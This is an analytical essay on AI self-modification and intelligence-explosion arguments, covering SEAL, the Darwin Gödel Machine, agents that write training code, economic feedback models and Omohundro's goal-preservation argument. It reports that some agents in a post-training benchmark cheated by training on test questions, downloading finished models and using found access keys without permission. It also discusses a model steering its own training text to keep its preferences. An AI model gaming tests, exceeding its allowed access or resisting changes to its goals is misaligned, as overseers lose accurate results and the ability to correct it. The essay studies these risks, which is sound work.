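| Weights | Change | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Instructions for making the next change | Model writes the template; people write the prompt that asks for it | Editable | Fixed | Editable |
| Code that carries out the change | Fixed | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Rule for choosing among versions | Fixed | Editable within each improver | Fixed | Fixed |
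| Evaluator | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

Wang and colleagues (2025) list editing the rule that selects and accepts changes as a separate form of self-modification. STOP comes closest to this, since the improver's code decides which candidate to return. But the designers still decide what earns a high score in all four systems.

### Changing weights and code together

Several systems from 2026 change both the weights and the scaffold. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes two that alternate between them. Co-Harness tests changes to the scaffold and then fine-tunes the model on records of its work with the improved scaffold. WHALE searches for better scaffold code and fine-tunes the model on selected outputs. In *SIA* (2026), the system improves the scaffold until further changes stop helping, and only then updates the weights.

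Changes to the model and changes to its scaffold can interfere with each other. A model that has learned to use one set of tools may do worse when the scaffold offers another, and a scaffold built to compensate for a model's weaknesses may get in the way after training removes them. More generally, *CoEvo-RSI* notes that changing the scaffold alters what the model has to do, and changing the model alters which scaffolds are effective.

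*Evo²* (2026) connects the two more directly. A single set of weights proposes changes to the scaffold and reflects on the results. The system then trains these weights on the proposed changes and their results, and the updated model guides the next search. In SEAL's outer loop, the model also learns from the effects of its own edits, but those edits are to its weights.

Adding weight updates does not always help. *CoTrace* (2026) compares ways of choosing which records to train on, while keeping the search, the training program and the rule for accepting new versions fixed. Updating the model contributed to the improvement in one of its cases but not in another. *CoTrace* also cites a finding that a successful attempt can be a poor training example, for instance if the model got stuck in a loop or had access to leaked answers. Training on such attempts could put bad habits into the weights,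 and a change to the scaffold would not remove them.

### Agents that write training code

Agents can also do the work that SEAL's developers did. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can turn a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into a useful assistant. The agent has ten hours and one high-end graphics processor. Its task might be to improve the score of a base model with 4 billion weights on a mathematics competition. In principle, the agent can choose the training data, the loss, the optimizer and the number of steps.

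The full test covers four small base models and seven benchmarks. The companies' own instruction-tuned versions of these models average 51.1%. Agents have beaten those versions on narrow goals. For instance, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a benchmark for using software functions, higher than the official version.

Broad improvement is harder. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 30.8% across the benchmarks with Qwen3-4B as the base model and 32.9% with SmolLM3-3B. Each average covers only one base model, so neither is exactly comparable with the 51.1%. The companies that made the official versions were also free to use more than ten hours on one processor.

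Some agents used their freedom to cheat. They trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or used access keys they had found to generate data without permission. All of these can raise a benchmark score without the agent finding a better way to train a model.

Human expertise helped even when agents were already allowed to do everything themselves. *AutoTrainess* (2026) gives an agent reusable instructions and tools, based on people's experience, for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation. Agents with this help consistently outperformed those that had only a command line.

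Each agent in *PostTrainBench* trained a separate, much smaller model, so none of them modified itself. An agent could use the same skills to train its own successor, and AI companies already use their models for part of that work.

### Do models that help build their successors modify themselves?

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published a figure for part of this work. Chen and colleagues cite an essay in which the company reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase.

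The figure is self-reported and refers to writing code, which is only part of building a model. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the essay as evidence. In their summary of it, the main remaining bottleneck is deciding which research problems matter.

Suppose one version of Claude writes much of the training code for the next. Whether it has modified itself depends partly on how the company builds the new version. If training starts from the old weights, the process resembles large-scale fine-tuning, and we can reasonably call the result a changed version of the same model. If training starts from random weights, the two models may share nothing but code, data and a name, and the old model can keep running unchanged alongside the new one.

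Calling the second case self-modification stretches the term. An engineer who designs a better computer has not modified herself, even if she later uses it. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction when they write that in automated AI research, improvement compounds "across systems, not within one". Yampolskiy similarly suggests that software which rewrites most of its code may be building a different system with the same goals.

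However, the same objection would count against some systems that researchers call self-modifying. When an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its code, it creates a new agent, and the parent stays unchanged in the archive. We call this self-modification because the child inherits most of its parent's code and can make the next change. A model's successor could also help make the next change, even if it inherited none of its predecessor's weights.

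One way to settle the matter is to apply "self-modification" to the whole line of models instead of any single one. Each model would then be a temporary part of a larger system that changes over time, much as each agent is part of the archive. But that system would also include the company's employees, computers and training data. As long as people choose the research goals and decide which model to release, the models are only one of the parts that modify the system.

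## Which arguments about recursive self-improvement still apply?

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers refined the argument, mostly assuming a system that could redesign any part of itself or build its own successor. A model that only writes its own training text can do neither, because its developers keep the rest of the learning procedure fixed. Some of the arguments still apply to it, because they depend more on how much each improvement contributes to the next than on how much of itself the system can rewrite.

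### Four versions of the argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Each machine builds a successor, so none has to change itself. Good did not show that each successor would be as large an improvement as the one before.

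Yudkowsky's essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008) is about what happens when an optimizer begins to optimize itself. Evolution produced the human brain, and people used their brains to build science and technology. Better tools sped up their work, but nobody used the tools to redesign the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking would be doing the equivalent. Yudkowsky expected this self-improvement either to peter out or to accelerate sharply, because only a narrow range of returns would lead to steady progress. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had rules for finding new rules that could also apply to themselves, but its self-improvement petered out.

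The philosopher David Chalmers set out the steps more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that people will probably create human-level AI by an *extendible* method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, since developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer, whereas human reproduction is not, since more of it doesn't produce smarter people. Extending the method then leads to AI that is more intelligent than people. To get from there to far greater intelligence, Chalmers also assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

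Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, expressed the speed of the process as a ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014):

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

Optimization power is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system does, so the effort grows as the system improves. Doubling the system's intelligence then makes improvement twice as fast if recalcitrance stays the same, but leaves the speed unchanged if recalcitrance doubles too.

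For a fast, self-driven acceleration, we can reduce these arguments to four assumptions:

- the system improves itself or builds an improved successor;
- the improvement reaches its ability to make further improvements;
- returns don't shrink too fast;
- no step that needs people sets the pace.

### What SEAL improves

The SEAL model clearly improves on the measure its developers chose. Whether it also gets better at improving itself depends on the kind of training. An inner update that stores the year a bridge closed is unlikely to help the model write better self-edits about photosynthesis. The outer loop, however, trains the skill of writing self-edits. The model produced by the first round wrote the candidates for the second, so what it had learned fed into the next round.

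That is a weak form of recursion. Being good at writing self-edits differs from being good at *learning* to write them, just as a good tennis player may not be a fast learner of tennis. In Yudkowsky's strong form, what a model learned in one round would also help it gain more from the next. The results with SEAL's standard prompt suggest otherwise, since accuracy on new passages rose by 4.0 percentage points in the first round and 3.3 in the second. Three of the other four prompts also gained less in the second round, while the question-and-answer prompt gained slightly more (5.5 points, then 5.9).

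These differences are small, and the gain might have shrunk only because the remaining questions were harder. A better test would give the original and the trained model the same new passages and computing budget, then compare how much each improved. The transfer experiment with hyperagents came closer to this, because it measured how well a rewritten improver produced new agents for an unfamiliar task.

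Training on selected outputs can also speed up and then slow down without any change to the learning procedure. In the earlier example with two possible outputs, a filter kept only the correct one, and the average push on the logit was $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. The effect of that push on $p$ is again proportional to $p(1-p)$. For small steps, the success rate therefore rises at a speed proportional to

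$$[p(1-p)]^2.$$

Improvement is nearly eight times as fast at a success rate of 50% as at 10%, but by 90% it has slowed to the speed it had at 10%. It slows because a fixed task with a maximum score leaves less and less to gain. Someone who measured only the first half of the process would see each improvement make the next one easier, and might expect this to continue.

### Why returns decide the matter

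Simple arithmetic with invented numbers can illustrate how much depends on returns. Suppose a system gains 10 points in its first round of self-improvement.

| Gain in each round | Total after 2 rounds | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each time: 10, 5, 2.5, … | 15 | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Shrinks more slowly: 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5, … | 15 | 22.8 | 29.3 | 36.0 |
| Stays at 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
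| Grows by 20% each time: 10, 12, 14.4, … | 22 | 74.4 | 259.6 | 1,866.9 |

Gains that halve can never total more than 20. Gains that grow by 20% total about 260 after ten rounds. In general, if the first gain is $g$ and each later gain is $r$ times the previous one, the total after $n$ rounds is

$$g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r}$$

for any $r$ other than 1. The total has a ceiling when $r$ is below 1 and none when $r$ is above it. All four systems in the table improve themselves, and each could be rewriting its own optimizer or only its own training text.

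The first two rows are identical for two rounds. But in the second row, where the gain in round $n$ is $10/n$, the total has no ceiling, although it grows very slowly and is only about 75 after 1,000 rounds. SEAL's two published rounds are therefore too few to show whether its improvement has a ceiling.

The time each round takes also matters. If every round takes a month, gains that grow by 20% per round lead to ordinary exponential growth. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the *generation time* and finds that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if this time rapidly approaches zero. He considers such growth harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. He also describes growth that is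 faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, such as $e^{t^2}$, whose percentage growth rate keeps rising.

### Is the feedback strong enough today?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to measure the returns to AI research as a whole. They ask whether AI progress could accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computing power. They call this *self-sustaining acceleration* and avoid defining recursive self-improvement.

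Their basic model has two main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. AI capabilities, $C$, rise with $A$ and with the computing power used for training. New algorithmic improvements arrive at a rate $\dot A$, which depends on researchers, on existing algorithms and on the help that AI gives. An *elasticity*, written $\varepsilon$, is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Progress in $A$ sustains its own acceleration if

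$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term is the direct effect of past progress on new discoveries, which is weaker if researchers have already found the easy improvements. The second is the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements.

Suppose the two terms add up to 0.5. If $A$, the stock of past improvements, becomes four times as large, the rate of discovery only doubles ($4^{0.5} = 2$), so percentage growth halves even though AI is helping. If the terms add up to 1.5, the same increase in $A$ raises the rate of discovery eightfold ($4^{1.5} = 8$), and percentage growth doubles. Rising percentage growth is a stricter condition than gains that grow by 20% per round, which in the long run only keep percentage growth constant.

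To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as the product of three numbers. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year. The second is how strongly capabilities respond to better algorithms. They estimate it at 6.5, measuring capabilities by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into a single score. The third is how strongly research productivity responds to capabilities. It has to exceed about 0.15 for the product to exceed 1, so one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

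The available evidence suggests that productivity rises about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, when the benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold increase is 9% per point, since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold increase over the same period.

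Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is very rough. They think engineers overestimated the benefit, and coding is only part of research. But an average can also hide a recent rise. If productivity had gone from twofold to fourfold over the last five of the 16 points, the return for those points would be about 15%, right at the threshold.

The same number can also be estimated from spending. If AI researchers simply substitute for more computing power, the return per point equals $\gamma S_K$, where $S_K$ is the share of research spending that goes to running AI models and $\gamma$ measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates for $\gamma$ of 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, about half of all research spending would have to go to running models to reach the required return. At 0.15, even all of it would fall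 slightly short. Nobody outside the companies knows this share, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

METR, a research group that tests the abilities of AI systems, published a note by two of the paper's authors. METR (2026) lists several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but doesn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them and can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

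Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold by treating improvement somewhat like an infection that spreads from one generation to the next. His reproduction number is

$$\mathcal R_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}.$$

Here $a$ is how much a more capable AI could raise later research productivity, $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that gets through the development process, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small extra improvement has growing effects in later generations if the expression is above 1, and fading effects if it is below 1.

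Burtsev concludes that fast progress doesn't prove self-amplification. A company could double its computing budget and improve its models rapidly while the reproduction number stays below 1. Conversely, a loop whose reproduction number has just passed 1 may look like ordinary progress for some time. The number may also fall below 1 again as research gets harder, so the acceleration could be strong but temporary.

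SEAL illustrates the role of $\chi$. Its outer loop discards the inner updates, so only the improved skill at writing self-edits carries over to the next round.

### Can better training text drive a loop?

A model can take part in such a loop without controlling its optimizer. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* counts both data and algorithms as software that AI could improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge arguing that most of what looks like algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, models that write much better training text could speed up AI development considerably, even if people still write all of the training program.

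Zweiger and colleagues cite a projection that developers will have trained leading models on all publicly available human text by 2028. They propose that a specialized SEAL model could then write new text for pre-training, so that later models would learn more without more human writing. Chalmers's argument fits this proposal well, because people could extend the method whether or not any model modifies itself.

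The fixed parts of training still limit how much better text can speed it up. In the earlier two-output example, training took about 56 steps even with perfect text, so if it took 200 with ordinary text, perfect text would make it at most 3.6 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about other parts of training. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's power can become at most twice as efficient. Once AI has made all the improvements it can to such a part, progress depends on whether it can also improve the rest. They expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which AI progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

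A model limited to writing text would be especially prone to such a spurt. It might develop much better ways of presenting facts and then be held back by its learning rate or architecture, which it couldn't change. Its developers could change either one, but then the improvement would depend partly on them.

### Do people set the pace?

In SEAL's outer loop, people supply the passages, questions and answers. The researchers could take these from an existing collection, so nobody had to wait for them. But suppose people needed two days to write questions for 50 new passages, and a round of training took six hours. Computers ten times as fast would shorten the whole cycle from 54 hours to 48.6, or only 10%. To speed it up further, the developers would have to automate question writing, with the risks of letting a model set its own test.

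The same calculation applies to AI companies, where people choose research goals and decide which models to release. In Burtsev's model, however much computing power speeds up the research, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most a factor of $\mathcal R_{AI}$ per development cycle. If $\mathcal R_{AI}$ is 1.5 and a new model takes six months to develop, the effect can grow by at most 50% in six months, and only shorter cycles would raise that rate.

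Human participation doesn't necessarily prevent self-amplification. People who quickly evaluate AI's work and put it to use may preserve nearly all of its benefit, while a fully automated process may lose most of the benefit if its results fail testing. Burtsev also shows that a group of companies can cross the threshold even when no single company does. For example, if two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own and pass improvements to each other with a strength of 0.6, their combined reproduction number is 1.2.

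GovAI's September 2026 paper *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* considers a future in which AI does all of this research. The paper is by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and others. They argue that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI systems, whereas companies could add the equivalent of millions by running copies of an AI researcher in parallel. These copies could build better successors, which would enlarge the workforce further. Chan and colleagues think this loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate, and could compress years of progress into months.

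Their argument is a modern version of Good's. It requires machines that can do AI research, but no machine has to rewrite itself. Anthropic says its models already do such research for 26% of its own work, with only high-level supervision. The argument also doesn't require growth toward infinity. Ten years of progress in ten months would be an intelligence explosion by the paper's definition, even if progress then slowed down.

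Adding workers doesn't by itself create a loop, though. If a thousand times as many researchers made discoveries 32 times as fast (the square root of 1,000, chosen for illustration), the speedup would be enormous but would happen only once. Whether the acceleration continued would depend on how much faster the next generation of AI could work and how much harder the remaining problems were. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good, arguing that full automation of research isn't enough for an explosion if returns fall too quickly. The Greek outlet InfoCom, in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), reports that Chan and his coauthors themselves name limited hardware, incomplete automation and diminishing returns as reasons an explosion might not happen.

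### The case for slower progress

Sceptics can point out that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, past discoveries have not made new ones easy enough for progress to accelerate without more and more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms find the same. Any acceleration would therefore have to come from AI's help with research. Some experts at a July 2025 workshop held by the research center CSET saw that help as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

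AI may also be taking the easiest improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, we can't infer much from its first hour about how many apples it will eventually pick. It may clear those branches quickly and then contribute very little, however many robots we add.

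The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives some evidence for this view. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contributors made 82 improvements that together sped up training 33-fold. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the already highly optimized program and up to $10,000 each for computing, and they contributed only small improvements. Progress from that point was hard because people had already found most of the easy changes, but an AI that drives its own progress would have to work under the same conditions.

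Computing power may be an even firmer limit. Researchers have found that many recent algorithmic improvements help large training runs more than small ones. As an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues consider

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T,$$

where $T$ is the computing power used for training. Suppose $T$ is 100. Raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles $C$ from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ from 100 to 1,000 then does nothing until the developers get more computers. No amount of clever software, or clever training text, would keep such a system improving on fixed hardware.

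Sceptics can add that the text a model writes for its own training contains no new observations. SEAL needs a passage to supply the facts, and it needs questions to show which self-edits worked. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that open-ended self-improvement still needs outside grounding. They also describe systems that confirm their own mistakes or produce less and less varied outputs. Cheong and colleagues found something similar in their experiments, where model-written templates grew more alike.

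The sceptics have the better case about SEAL. Its gains are modest, its task has a maximum score, and people supply most of what makes the training useful. Their argument is weaker for AI development as a whole, where the return to more capable models appears to be rising and experiments can produce new observations. A narrow skill might also lead to a broader one. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that optimizes benchmarks and discovers how to build models that learn from little data and update their own weights during use. Such a discovery would make self-editing much more powerful, but it would come from research on the learning procedure, which SEAL's developers kept fixed.

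### Would a self-improving system keep its goals?

Other arguments concern what a self-modifying system would try to achieve, and they need different assumptions. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with a goal will usually try to preserve it. His example is an agent that loves books. If somebody changed it to enjoy burning them, its future self would destroy what its present self values. The agent judges this change by its present goal and therefore rejects it.

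We can write the argument as a comparison. An agent with utility function $U$ accepts a change $m$ only if

$$\mathbb E[U \mid m] > \mathbb E[U \mid \text{no change}].$$

The same $U$ appears on both sides. An agent that valued books at +1 each would expect a large loss from becoming a book burner, even if its future self would enjoy burning them. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent with so little memory that storing its full goal would take up too much of it. A Gödel machine fits this argument closely, because it adopts a new utility function only if that function is better according to the old one.

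SEAL's model doesn't make this comparison, since it can't decline an update. Nothing in the training process protects any goals or preferences the model may have, so they could drift as a side effect. The developers would notice only if they tested for it, since the reward depends on answers to factual questions.

Omohundro's argument doesn't strictly require an agent to have final approval over a change, however. The agent only needs to be able to foresee the change and influence it. A model that writes its own training text has some influence. SEAL's reward does not distinguish between two self-edits that lead to equally good answers, even if one also strengthens an unrelated preference. Subliminal learning shows that text can pass on a preference without mentioning it. A model would still need to understand these effects and choose its words because of them, which is much harder than learning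 to write useful implications of a passage. This weaker form of the argument therefore applies to possible future models that know how their text will change them.

Even an agent that tried to keep its goals might be unable to prove that a change was safe. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in a formal system $T$, that an action achieves its goal. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule in the same system. The agent can't check all the successor's future proofs in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever $T$ proves about an action is true.

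For a particular statement $\varphi$, such as "this action achieves the goal", the guarantee is

$$\Box_T\varphi \rightarrow \varphi,$$

which means "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". *Löb's theorem* concerns what happens when $T$ itself proves this guarantee:

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box_T\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi,$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". The agent can therefore prove the guarantee only for statements that it can already prove directly. If it could prove the guarantee for every action, it could also prove that every action achieves the goal, including absurd ones.

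Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where $\varphi$ is "0 = 1". The guarantee then amounts to "$T$ never proves that 0 = 1", which means that $T$ is consistent. No consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

The agent could trust a successor that used a weaker formal system, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor would have to choose a still weaker system for its own successor. If the first agent started with ten systems, each able to prove only the next weaker one reliable, the chain would end at the tenth system.

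This obstacle could matter for a Gödel machine even when it makes a small rewrite. A faster proof searcher finds later rewrites sooner, but this helps only if those rewrites are improvements. To count that advantage, the machine would have to trust proofs it has not yet seen. It might avoid the problem if the immediate benefit alone justified the rewrite.

The Löbian obstacle applies only to an agent that approves its successors and requires proof to do so. SEAL and the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on test scores instead, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent them from changing. However, tests can miss harmful effects. If a model began to approve its own updates based on tests, Omohundro's argument would apply to it, but the Löbian obstacle still would not.

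The table applies each argument to a model that writes its own training text while its developers control the outer loop, as in SEAL.

| Argument | Does it apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good: machines design better machines | Does not apply | The model writes training text and does not design a successor. The argument becomes relevant when AI does AI research. |
| Yudkowsky: optimization reaches the optimizer | Applies in weaker form | The outer loop improves the skill of writing self-edits, while the procedure that trains this skill stays the same. |
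| Chalmers: people extend the method and get greater intelligence | Applies in weaker form | People can add rounds, data and better prompts, but SEAL's gains shrank, and they were gains in storing facts. |
| Bostrom: optimization power against recalcitrance | Applies | The ratio covers any system that improves. People still supply most of the effort, so SEAL is well before the crossover. |
| Cunningham and colleagues, Burtsev: feedback must outweigh rising difficulty | Applies | The condition doesn't depend on which part of the system changes. SEAL's shrinking gains give no sign that it meets the condition. |
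| Omohundro: an agent preserves its goals | Does not apply | The model doesn't judge or approve its updates. A weaker form could apply to a model that foresaw how its text would change it. |
| Löbian obstacle: an agent can't prove that its successor's reasoning is reliable | Does not apply | Neither the model nor its developers require a proof before an update. |
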